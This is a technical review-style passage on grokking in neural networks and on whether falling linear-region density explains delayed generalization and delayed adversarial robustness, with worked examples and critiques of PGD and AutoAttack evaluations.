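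Their own experiments measure mutual information, which is how much information a hidden layer's output carries about the input. They trained small transformers on division modulo 96 and on combining permutations of five objects. In the division task, the training error fell to zero after about 5,000 steps, and the network generalized after about 100,000. The mutual information rose during fitting and then fell, peaking at about the time the test error began its late decline.

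They took their claims about region density and the linear mapping number from Humayun and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues, and did not measure either quantity themselves. They say the number of regions across the whole input space falls in the second phase, and suggest three ways this could happen: two boundaries can turn until they no longer cross, a boundary can leave the relevant part of the input space, or several boundaries can merge.

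Region counts do not support an overall fall in the number of linear regions. Humayun and colleagues measured density only around selected points, and region boundaries can gather near the decision boundary without reducing the total number of regions. A local fall in density therefore does not show that the network's partition has become simpler everywhere, although the network may still compress information about its examples.

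### Does the fall cause generalization?

The timing of the fall relative to generalization is not entirely clear. Humayun and colleagues write in 2024 that the second descent always precedes the start of delayed generalization or robustness. Yet the earlier version of their paper places a second rise just before generalization in the enlarged-weight runs, with the final fall afterwards. The second descent comes before generalization if it means the dip between the two peaks, but if it means the final fall, the network may already have started to generalize by then.

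To settle this, one would have to choose in advance a rule for when each change begins, such as the first step at which a smoothed curve has moved 10% of the way to its final value, and then compare the times over many training runs. Even if the fall consistently came first, that would not prove it causes generalization, because a third change might produce both, the fall sooner.

Evidence from ordinary training rules out a general link between the late fall in density and generalization. MNIST networks with the usual starting weights reached their peak test accuracy during the first descent, long before the late fall. Batch normalization largely removes the fall, but networks that use it still learn to classify new images. The networks trained on random labels went through the fall without generalizing. The fall is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization, though it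 could still play a part when generalization is delayed.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, show that even delayed generalization does not need it. Their model has no activation functions, so it computes one affine function over the whole input space and has no neuron boundaries to move. The first input is εy, where y is the correct label (−1 or 1) and ε is a small number. The other d inputs, z, are pure noise. The model's output is

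f = u·v·(εy) + w·z,

where u, v and the list w are learned.

With small ε, the model fits the noise quickly but takes time of order 1/ε to learn the useful input. Let θ = εuv be the contribution of the useful input. Test accuracy is the probability that a standard normal random variable is below θ/‖w‖, so reaching 95% requires θ ≥ 1.645‖w‖. In the paper's example with 400 training examples and 360 noise inputs, this happens when θ reaches about 0.83, where 1 would mean that the model's output comes entirely from the useful input.

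Gning and Dohmatob proved when this delay occurs and how long it lasts. The delay does not require weight decay, and too much weight decay can prevent the model from ever reaching the target accuracy. Their result shows that grokking can happen without region migration, but it does not rule out migration as the cause in a ReLU network, where other mechanisms may be involved.

Changing the density directly would be a better test. One could copy a network once it has fitted its training examples, then compare copies that differ from then on only in the treatment below.

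| Treatment | Expected effect if the fall causes generalization |
|---|---|
| Hold boundaries close to the data | Generalization comes later or not at all |
| Push boundaries away from the data early | Generalization comes sooner |
| Apply the same penalties around random points | Little or no effect |
| Copy the weight size of each treated network at every step | Little or no effect |

The region-seeding penalty from the previous section could hold boundaries close to the data if it divided each pre-activation by the length of its gradient. Otherwise, the network could lower the penalty just by shrinking its weights.

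Researchers have already run experiments of this kind on other proposed causes. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, pushed a network's internal representations towards chosen structures. With the correct structure for the task, 22 of 30 runs generalized. With a structure that combined the same basic features wrongly, 14 of 15 did, but only the correct structure made networks generalize sooner. Random structure prevented generalization. Howe also copied the weight size from the treated runs into 15 ordinary runs, and none of them generalized, so weight size alone did not explain the effect.

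*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes a similar experiment on spectral entropy, which is low when a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. Blocking the usual fall in entropy while keeping the weight size constant delayed grokking by an average of 5,020 steps, but all ten runs still generalized. The delay was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

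A third design tests separately whether a change is necessary for grokking and whether it is sufficient. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes earlier runs in which removing part of the gradient prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature through which that part was thought to act had no effect. For region density, one corresponding test would hold the region boundaries in place, and the other would push them away from the data.

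Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) come closest to such a test in *GrokAlign*. They add a penalty on the network's Jacobian, the matrix A in the affine function Ax + b that applies at each training example. They prove that, if b is zero and the size of A is limited, every row of A in the network with the lowest loss is a multiple of the example x. They call this alignment the cause of grokking and find that the penalty produces grokking much sooner than weight decay does.

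This is evidence that limiting the slope can speed up grokking, but it doesn't isolate the boundaries' role, because the penalty acts on the slope and any movement of boundaries is a side effect. Most of the networks also have no biases, so every first-layer boundary passes through the origin and can only rotate. The theorem describes the best network under the slope limit, but doesn't show that training becomes aligned at the moment generalization begins.

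### Other explanations of grokking

A well-known alternative is circuit efficiency, which Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023. A circuit is a part of a network that performs a particular computation. On this account, a network first learns a circuit that memorizes the training data, because that is easier to learn. The network eventually comes to rely on a circuit that generalizes, because that circuit uses the network's weights more efficiently.

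Humayun and colleagues connect this idea to regions by treating the neurons that are active in each region as a circuit, so fewer regions near an example mean fewer circuits there. This differs from using "circuit" to mean a procedure that the network carries out. A network could use one procedure to add any two numbers while its activation pattern changed from one pair to the next, and counting activation patterns would not reveal the shared procedure.

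A shift to a more efficient solution could explain both a late fall in density and late generalization, if that solution happens to need fewer bends near the data. The fall would then be a result of the shift rather than the cause of generalization. Weight decay pushes networks towards efficient solutions, but it cannot be the only pressure that does so, because de Mello Koch and Ghosh's transformers grokked without it.

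Another explanation is the lazy-to-rich shift from the previous section, in which a network starts to learn new features only after it has fitted its training examples. Large starting weights tend to make training lazier, so this explanation correctly predicts the delay in the MNIST runs with enlarged weights.

The crossing count in those runs rose from early in training. This seems to conflict with this explanation, under which density should stay close to its starting value while the network is lazy. The conflict may be due to the scale of the measurement. The crossing count detects only boundaries very close to an image, so tiny movements of those boundaries can change it a lot while the weights stay almost the same.

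Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the shift may be one case of a more general pattern in which a fast process and a slow one run at the same time. In their model, the fast process fits noise and the slow one learns the useful input. This could explain why so many quantities change together during grokking, because anything that depends on the slow process will change late, whether or not it affects generalization.

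*Noise-driven escape from metastable phases explains grokking in deep neural networks* attributes delayed generalization to the network getting stuck in a metastable state, which is stable against small disturbances but not the best available, like a ball in a shallow dip above a valley. The random choice of examples in each batch adds noise to training, and the network stays there until the noise carries it over the barrier. In experiments on linear networks, the waiting time varied by a factor of about 100 and followed the law that physicists use for such escapes.

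Under this account, more noise should shorten the delay. Humayun and colleagues' batch-size experiment suggests the opposite, but it concerns accuracy on adversarial examples and doesn't isolate the effect of noise. Varying the noise while keeping the number of examples per step constant would be a fairer test. Linear networks, like Gning and Dohmatob's model, have no neuron boundaries, which again shows that a long delay does not require region migration.

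Numerical precision can affect whether and when a network generalizes. Suppose a two-class classifier scores the correct class 17 higher than the other. The standard loss is then log(1 + e⁻¹⁷). In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e⁻¹⁷ rounds to 1, so the loss becomes exactly zero and some or all of the training signal disappears. Howe's weight-matched runs failed in a related way, with scores that grew until they saturated. If training stalls for this reason, the delay in generalization depends on numerical precision, and boundaries near the data may have stopped moving.

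Different explanations can hold for different networks. Most make no predictions about density, so measuring it does little to help choose between them. The exception is region migration, which predicts that holding the boundaries in place will delay generalization even when the weight size and the loss change as usual.

### Do deep networks "always" grok?

The title *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* claims more than the experiments show. Only the MNIST networks with enlarged starting weights and the modular-addition transformer showed delayed generalization in the usual sense. In the other networks, accuracy on ordinary test data levelled off much earlier, and accuracy on adversarial examples improved later. The word "always" depends on a wider definition of grokking that includes delayed robustness.

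Even with this definition, there are exceptions. Humayun and colleagues report that the late improvement was absent or much delayed with batch normalization. They used only the Adam optimizer and leave ordinary stochastic gradient descent to future work. Elsewhere they describe grokking as widespread or common, which fits their evidence better.

In other studies, some models never generalize. Eight of Howe's 30 runs with the correct structure did not generalize. Gning and Dohmatob's model can generalize early, late or never, depending on the strength of the useful input, the amount of weight decay and the number of examples.

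A finite experiment also cannot refute the strongest version of the claim, because a network that has not grokked after 100,000 steps might need a million, as Power and colleagues' division network did. A testable version would have to specify the type of network, the training method and a maximum number of steps.

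## Adversarial robustness

The claim that deep networks "always" grok rests largely on delayed robustness, the late rise in accuracy on adversarial examples. Humayun and colleagues attribute this rise to region migration, in which neuron boundaries move away from an example. The network is then affine over a larger area around that example, and they expect this to make the network harder to fool.

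### The experiments

Throughout training, Humayun and colleagues measured robust accuracy by running PGD on test inputs. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16 or 0.20. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest of these limits is about 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale of an ordinary image file, and the largest is 51. The attack took 100 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets, and each step changed every pixel value by 0.0156.

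| Network | Data | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | Rose from about step 10,000 and almost equalled ordinary accuracy by step 200,000 |
| Fully connected, 4 layers of 200 | 1,000 MNIST images | Rose from about step 10,000 |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Rose late in training |
| ResNet18 | Imagenette | Rose late in training |
| GPT, 12 layers | Shakespeare text | Rose during the second descent |

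These networks had the usual starting weights and no batch normalization, and only the MNIST network had weight decay.

The GPT model predicts the next character of a text. Characters are discrete, so the attack altered their embeddings by up to 0.03 per coordinate. Because typing cannot produce such changes, the result shows that the model became less sensitive to small changes in the embeddings, not that it became more robust to changes in the text. The density began its second descent before ordinary test accuracy had peaked, and it kept falling while robust accuracy rose.

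With a larger MNIST training set, the improvement came earlier at every attack size. In the MNIST runs with enlarged starting weights, robust accuracy rose and fell periodically, and at each peak the neuron boundaries were more concentrated around the decision boundary. Measuring such a network's robustness at a single late checkpoint could therefore be misleading.

The ResNet18 result is surprising because it would mean that a network trained with no defence is almost as accurate under attack as it is without an attack. When Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks that other researchers had trained to resist changes of this kind, the average robust accuracy under their strongest version of PGD was about 49%. It therefore matters how strong the attack on the ResNet18 was.

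On colour images, the curves for the two largest perturbation sizes may overstate robustness because the attack takes too few steps. Ten steps of 0.0156 can move a pixel value by at most 0.156. If the attack starts from the original image, it cannot reach the limits of 0.16 or 0.20, so it is the same attack at both settings. A random starting point would extend its range somewhat.

### Could weak gradients have fooled PGD?

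As the first section mentioned, a very confident network can leave PGD with no gradient to follow. For the standard cross-entropy loss, Croce and Hein write the gradient as

(p_y − 1)·∇s_y + Σ pᵢ·∇sᵢ,

where s are the network's scores, p are the probabilities it computes from them, y is the correct class, and the sum runs over the other classes. When p_y is close to 1, every factor in front of a gradient is close to 0.

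Small factors alone don't weaken the attack, because this version of PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But in 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to 1 once the correct class's score leads by about 17. The first term then becomes zero, so the attack stops pushing the correct score down and only pushes the others up. At a lead of around 100, the other terms become zero too.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a published CIFAR-10 network. They divided all its scores by 10, 100 or 1,000, which cannot change any prediction, and ran 100 steps of PGD with an attack size of 0.031. With the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. With the divided scores, the same attack gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

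Their remedy is a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

DLR = −(s_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Multiplying every class score (logit) by 1,000 doesn't change the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, because its numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. AutoAttack uses both DLR and cross-entropy. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks that read voting data and often gave one of two classes a probability of exactly 1. This left projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks with zero gradients, and a modified version of DLR solved the problem.

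Delayed robustness appears during long training with cross-entropy and no weight decay, which favours this failure because it can keep scaling up the scores. PGD could then become less effective as training goes on, and robust accuracy would seem to rise even if the network were no harder to fool.

The MNIST result is less exposed to this problem. Fahradyan and colleagues follow Humayun and colleagues' set-up and train their MNIST networks with squared error, which penalizes scores that overshoot their targets.

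Region migration might also make PGD more reliable. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) studies TRADES, a method that trains networks on adversarial examples. Some runs ended with overestimated robust accuracy, and these tended to have jagged loss surfaces, where gradients are a poor guide. If bends move away from the data, the loss surface near the data should become smoother. The study also found that accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack can stay nearly steady even when the attack is starting to fail by other measures, so steady accuracy is weak evidence that the attack is working.

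### Checks with stronger attacks

Humayun and colleagues ran one check with AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients. In an appendix figure, accuracy under AutoAttack also rises during delayed generalization, which is evidence against the idea that PGD's failures explain all of the rise seen under PGD. But they do not give the network or the attack size for this figure, so we cannot tell from it whether the ResNet18 result holds at attack sizes of 0.03 or above.

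Fahradyan and colleagues overlooked this figure, writing that the 2024 paper used only PGD. They repeated the experiments with AutoAttack on more networks and found that robust accuracy rose as the crossing count fell.

| Network | Data | Attack size |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected with skip connections | MNIST | 0.03 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 |
| Vision transformer (Tiny) | CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 |
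| Vision transformer (Small) | Imagenette | 0.0025 |
| GPT | Shakespeare text, embeddings | 0.01 |
| Pythia 160M | The Pile, embeddings | 0.001 |

The MNIST result is good support for delayed robustness, because the attack was as large as the smallest one in the original experiments. The attack on colour images was 12 times smaller, at 0.0025, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The smaller vision transformer may have become more robust during training, but it was still easy to fool, because it changed its prediction on about 60% of images under attack in a later test, presumably at the same attack size.

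Fahradyan and colleagues also shortened AutoAttack. They ran each gradient-based attack for 10 steps instead of the standard 100, with five restarts. They limited the gradient-free attack to 2,000 tries per image instead of 5,000 and did not apply it to text. A full-strength attack would probably have found more adversarial examples.

They saw a similar pattern in Pythia 1.4B, a larger language model, although the density fell and robustness rose relatively early in training. They suggest this is because its training set is much larger. This fits the finding that robustness improves earlier on MNIST with more training images.

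Walker and colleagues found a counterexample to the claim that robustness always improves with training. They trained a convolutional network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 steps with weight decay, and its accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of size 4/255 (about 0.016) declined as training continued. The network had no biases, and longer training might have reversed the decline. But 36,000 steps is well past the point at which Humayun and colleagues' ResNet18 began to improve, and batch normalization cannot explain the decline because the network did not use it.

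Passing AutoAttack does not prove robustness either. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) shows that one defence is not robust, even though it had withstood several of the best available attacks.

### Low density without robustness, and robustness without low density

Even if robust accuracy rises as density falls, that wouldn't show that low density makes a network robust, because a network can have either property without the other.

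A ReLU network can have no neuron boundaries near the data and still be vulnerable to small changes in its input. For example, suppose a classifier scores 784-pixel images by a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". We can build this classifier as a ReLU network whose hidden neurons have biases so large that they are on for every possible image, which leaves no neuron boundary near the data. If an image has a score of 3.92, changing every pixel by 0.005 in the worst direction lowers the score by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92, so any larger change in that direction switches the label from "cat" to "dog".

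*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that, for a linear classifier with two classes, the distance to a change of class is the score divided by the size of the weights, called the normalized margin. The measure of size depends on how the attacker is limited. If the change to each pixel is limited, the size is the sum of the absolute weights, so a score of 3.92 gives a distance of 3.92/784 = 0.005. If the overall length of the change is limited, the size is the length of the weight vector, and the distance is 3.92/28 = 0.14.

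The opposite case can occur in a network with a single input x. Suppose its score starts at 1 and its slope switches between 0.1 and −0.1 each time x increases by 0.001. The score then zigzags between 1 and 1.0001, with 1,000 neuron boundaries per unit of length. An attacker who can move x by up to 0.2 in either direction can reach about 400 of these boundaries but cannot bring the score near 0.

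| | Neuron boundaries within reach of a 0.2 attack | Gradient length | Score | Change needed per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0 | 28 | 3.92 | 0.005 |
| The same, with its score divided by 1,000 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.00392 | 0.005 |
| Zigzag | about 400 | 0.1 | about 1 | more than 0.2 |

The second row shows that a small gradient doesn't guarantee robustness either. Its gradient is smaller than the zigzag's, but its lead over the other class is also smaller. An input is robust when its score is large compared with how much an attacker can change that score.

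These functions are artificial, but in trained classifiers density and robustness may well be linked. If the bends gather at the decision boundary and the function becomes nearly flat around the data, the density near the data falls and the network becomes harder to fool. The protection then comes from the flatness, because a large region with a steep slope would not make the network robust.

### Attacks reach much further than density measurements

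Another problem is that the crossing count covers a tiny neighbourhood compared with an attack. If an attacker changes each of D input values by ε, the change has a Euclidean length of ε√D. The table compares this length with the radius r used for the crossing count.

| Experiment | Attack size ε | Length of the change | Radius r | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.005 | 168 |
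| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1.66 | 0.005 | 333 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 11.1 | 0.005 | 2,217 |
| Imagenette, at 224 × 224 pixels | 0.03 | 11.6 | 0.0001 | 116,000 |
| Fahradyan and colleagues' ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 | 0.14 | 0.001 | 139 |

The difference is even greater when measured towards a particular neuron's boundary. An attacker can use the neuron's weights to choose the sign of each input change so that every change moves the input towards the boundary. For a first-layer neuron with random, normally distributed weights and 3,072 inputs, an attack of size 0.03 can move the input about 1.3 towards the boundary. The 25 random directions used in the crossing count reach only about 0.0002, as calculated earlier, so the attack reaches more than 6,000 times as far.

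A fall in the count therefore doesn't show that the network is affine over the area an attack can reach. The smoothed density covers longer distances, about 0.035 on MNIST at a noise level of 0.05. But an attack of size 0.03 can reach about 0.67, roughly 19 times as far.

The measurements might still track robustness if boundaries move away over all these distances at once. To test this, one could repeat the crossing count at several radii, up to the length of the adversarial perturbation. A more direct test would use ExactLine at each checkpoint to count the neuron boundaries between an image and the adversarial example that the attack finds. If region migration explains delayed robustness, that count should also fall.

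### Total variation as a link between density and robustness

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* proposes a link between density and robustness through total variation, which is the length of the network's gradient with respect to its input, averaged over the data. Theorem 7 shows that low smoothed density limits total variation if the later layers do not magnify changes too much.

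The proof has three steps:

1. Choose a layer ℓ, and let C_ℓ be the greatest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a change in that layer's output. This is a Lipschitz constant. By the chain rule, the length of the network's gradient is at most C_ℓ times the sum of the gradient lengths of the neurons in that layer.
2. Write this inequality for each of the L layers and add them up. If C is the largest of the constants, L times the network's gradient length is at most C times the sum of the gradient lengths of all the neurons.
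3. Average over the data and the noise, and replace the sum of gradient lengths with the density. This uses a lower limit on the probability density of a noisy bias, which holds only for pre-activations within some distance η of zero.

The result is

density ≥ (L·c/C) · total variation − error terms, where c = exp(−η²/2σ²)/(√(2π)σ).

The error terms account for pre-activations further than η from zero and for neurons that cannot affect the output.

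The constant C is needed because total variation, unlike density, depends on the output weights. An example is the single-neuron network v·max(0, 2x − 1) with noise of σ = 0.5, which predicts one class when its output is above v/2 and the other when it is below. The table shows the effect of increasing the output weight v at x = 1.

| Output weight v | Density | Gradient length | C | Distance to a change of class |
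|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 20 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 200 | 100 | 0.25 |

The gradient grows a hundredfold while the density stays the same, so no fixed bound could connect the two without dividing by C. The last column shows that robustness doesn't change either, so total variation alone does not measure robustness.

Patel and Montúfar also argue that small gradients make it harder for methods such as PGD to find adversarial examples. But a PGD attack with a limit on each pixel uses only the signs of the gradient, so small gradients don't shrink its steps. They protect the network only if they keep its scores from changing enough to alter the predicted class.

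### A guarantee in one dimension

Proposition 6 of the same paper accounts for the size of the score, but only for networks with a single input. Here a negative score means the other class. Suppose the score at a point is above γ and the probability density of the data is at least c within a distance ε of the point. If the total variation is at most c·γ, there is no adversarial example within that distance.

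For the interval to contain an adversarial example, the score must fall by more than γ inside it, so the integral of the slope's absolute value over the interval must exceed γ. The data density is at least c throughout the interval, so the interval alone contributes more than c·γ to the total variation.

If the data are spread evenly, the condition is too strict to be useful. For inputs spread evenly between −2 and 2, the density is 0.25 everywhere. A total variation of at most 0.25γ means that the score's rises and falls between −2 and 2 add up to at most γ. The score therefore cannot become negative in that range, so the network puts every input in the same class.

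The guarantee is useful when few data lie near the decision boundary. Suppose the data density is 0.49 between −2 and −1 and between 1 and 2, and 0.01 in the gap between −1 and 1. Let the score be −1 to the left of the gap, 1 to the right and x inside it. Its total variation is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. At x = 1.5, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.4, the limit on total variation is 0.49 × 0.9 = 0.44, so the guarantee holds. At x = 1.2, an interval of the same width extends into the gap, and the limit falls to 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The guarantee fails there, even though the class does not change until x = 0.

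The proof doesn't extend to images. With a single input, a dip of depth 1 that extends a distance ρ to each side has a slope of 1/ρ over a length of 2ρ, so it contributes 2 (times the data density) however narrow it is. With two inputs, a cone-shaped dip of the same depth and radius ρ has the same slope over an area of πρ², so it contributes πρ (times the data density), which approaches zero as the dip narrows. With two or more inputs, a network can therefore have adversarial examples close to its data and almost no total variation.

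### When density and total variation part ways

Patel and Montúfar tested the link between density and robustness on a network with four layers of 200 neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST images. When the starting weights were twice the usual scale, density and total variation both fell late in training, and robust accuracy rose. This is consistent with low density reducing the gradients and smaller gradients making the network more robust.

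With the usual starting weights, the density still fell and robust accuracy still rose, but total variation went up late in training. They acknowledge that their theory does not fully describe such cases. This is a problem for the proposed explanation, because robustness improved without the fall in total variation that was supposed to cause it.

A rise in total variation does not contradict Theorem 7, since C can rise too. To check this, the researchers estimated C by multiplying the weight matrices of the later layers, as if every neuron were on. Their estimate of the theorem's lower bound fell along with the density, and eight repeated runs gave similar results. They conclude that the later layers were magnifying changes more strongly.

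If so, total variation may have gone up mainly because the network's scores grew. The table of output weights shows that larger scores alone do not make a network easier to fool. Dividing each gradient by the correct class's lead would remove the effect of score size. If robust accuracy rose because the network became flatter relative to its scores, this ratio should fall even in the runs with the usual starting weights.

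The estimate of C is rough, however, because switching a neuron off can make a network steeper. The function max(0, 10x) − max(0, 10x − 10) has a slope of 10 between 0 and 1, where only the first neuron is on. Above 1, both neurons are on and their effects cancel, so the slope is 0. Multiplying weight matrices as if every neuron were on can therefore underestimate C.

The size of c is a more serious concern. For this check, Patel and Montúfar set η to 1, which they found made the bound tightest, but they do not state the noise level σ. If σ was 0.05, as in their map of the Stanford Bunny network, the factor exp(−η²/2σ²) is exp(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The bound would then hold for practically any density and total variation, so the theorem would explain very little about what happened during training.

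### Removing very large activations

Fahradyan and colleagues altered trained networks as well as comparing curves. They focused on massive activations, a few values in a network's hidden layers that grow far larger than the rest. They proposed that these activations push an input's internal representation away from the neuron boundaries.

If one of a neuron's inputs is very large and the neuron gives it enough weight, the pre-activation will be far from zero. Suppose a neuron has a bias of 0.5, a weight of 0.6 on the large input, and weights with a norm of 0.8 on the other inputs. Suppose also that the norm of the other inputs is less than a tenth of the large input. By Proposition 3.1, the input vector is more than 1 away from the neuron's boundary whenever the large input exceeds (1 + 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.08), or about 2.9. The result extends to whole networks with skip connections, but the proof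 does not cover attention or normalization layers.

To test the idea, researchers set the largest activations to zero and compared the result with that of zeroing the same number chosen at random. "Consistency" is the percentage of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are correct.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Crossing count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
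| Vision transformer (Tiny) | none | 71.9 | 39.8 | 47.6 |
| | 4 largest | 59.4 | 21.9 | 62.0 |
| | 4 random | 71.7 | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GPT | none | 63.5 | 59.4 | 11.7 |
| | 4 largest | 26.0 | 2.0 | 43.1 |
| | 4 random | 63.7 | 57.3 | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.2 | 6.6 | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.1 | 1.0 | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.6 | 6.1 | 2,518 |

Removing the largest activations raised the crossing count and lowered consistency in all three networks, while removing random ones changed little. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between the two quantities, because it shows that the same activations affect both.

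This result does not show that the extra neuron boundaries made the networks fragile. Accuracy also fell sharply, from 63.5% to 26.0% in the GPT model, so the change damaged the networks in other ways. A damaged network may give its top class a much smaller lead over the second, which alone would make its predictions easier to change. Comparing inputs with the same lead before and after the change would help separate these effects.

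The proof has a similar gap. It gives conditions under which no neuron boundary crosses a neighbourhood of the input, so the network is affine there. This does not guarantee robustness, because the linear classifier with a score of 3.92 was easy to fool despite being affine everywhere.

### Training networks to have larger or more linear regions

Large regions can guarantee robustness if the decision boundary is also far away. The affine function in an input's region determines how far the input is from a change of class, but it is valid only inside that region. A perturbation therefore cannot change the predicted class if it is smaller than both the distance to the edge of the region and the distance at which the affine function would change the class.

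The three-neuron network from the first section, which predicts "cat" when its output is above ½, shows how this works.

| Point | Distance to the region's edge | Distance to a change of class | Guaranteed safe up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The guarantee is exact at the first point because the decision boundary lies inside its region. The second point is safe up to 0.28, but the nearby edge of its region limits the guarantee to 0.07. Enlarging that region would improve the guarantee without changing which inputs are misclassified.

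In ordinary networks, the guarantee is far too small to be useful. In Hanin and Rolnick's measurements on MNIST, the distance from an image to the nearest neuron boundary in a network with 800 neurons is typically no more than about 0.002, while an attack that changes every pixel by 0.03 moves the image a distance of 0.84.

In 2019, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein proposed training networks to have larger linear regions around the training examples. Their method adds a penalty when an example's distance to the nearest neuron boundary or to the decision boundary is below a target, which pushes both kinds of boundary away from the example. Including both distances avoids large regions with a decision boundary running through them. Croce and Hein wrote a year later that when the allowed changes to the input were large, provable defences, including this one, could not yet compete on datasets such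 as CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples.

In 2019, Lee and colleagues also published a method for enlarging linear regions. Their main aim was to make a network's gradients stable around each input, since people use gradients to explain predictions. A stable gradient can still be steep, so this aim is not the same as robustness.

In the same year, Qin and colleagues penalized nonlinearity in the loss instead of trying to remove neuron boundaries. Their penalty measures the largest gap, within the attacker's reach of a training example, between the loss and a straight-line prediction based on the gradient at that example. A second term limits how much that prediction can change, because a perfectly linear loss can still rise steeply. This training also makes gradients a better guide for attackers, so PGD is less likely to overestimate the network's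 robustness.

Humayun and colleagues cite Qin and colleagues to support the idea that large linear regions around the training data lead to robustness. But a loss can be nearly linear over an area that contains thousands of regions if neighbouring regions have similar slopes. The distinction between a nearly linear loss and large linear regions is important because Gamba and colleagues found that the number of regions is a poor measure of how much a function bends.

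Walker and colleagues penalize the slope directly, through the Jacobian. In the CIFAR-10 experiment where robust accuracy declined with weight decay alone, this penalty improved it. They also trained a small network on inputs of 40,000 numbers, where the first two determined the label and the rest were noise. The network first learned to classify new examples and became insensitive to changes in the noise only later, once weight decay had started to shrink its slopes. With the penalty, it became insensitive much earlier. These results favour slope over region size as the explanation for robustness, although the second experiment used random noise rather than changes chosen by an attacker.

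### Adversarially trained networks

If a low density of linear regions near the data makes networks robust, adversarially trained networks should have fewer neuron boundaries near their data than ordinary networks of similar accuracy. Recent comparisons of the two have measured other aspects of their geometry, not this density.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compares two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16, each trained with and without adversarial examples. It measures how far images are from the decision boundary and how the boundary curves. The type of training made much more difference than the architecture. With adversarial training, the decision boundary was further from the images in the WideResNet than in the ResNet-50.

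In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej and Cloninger (2026) trained fully connected networks on MNIST with three adversarial training methods and tracked how the networks' internal representations of the data changed. Adversarial training altered the structure of these representations, but ranking the defences by representation stability could give the opposite order to ranking them by robust accuracy. A geometric measure can therefore distinguish robust networks from ordinary ones without showing which defence works best, and the same could be true of region density.

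Walker and colleagues add that their own penalty makes networks robust by aligning the Jacobian with the data, but adversarial training works differently. If networks can become robust in several ways, some of those ways may leave many neuron boundaries near the data. One could test whether low density is typical of robust networks, or only of those that became robust late in ordinary training, by measuring the crossing count at several radii in ordinary and adversarially trained networks with the same architecture and no batch normalization.
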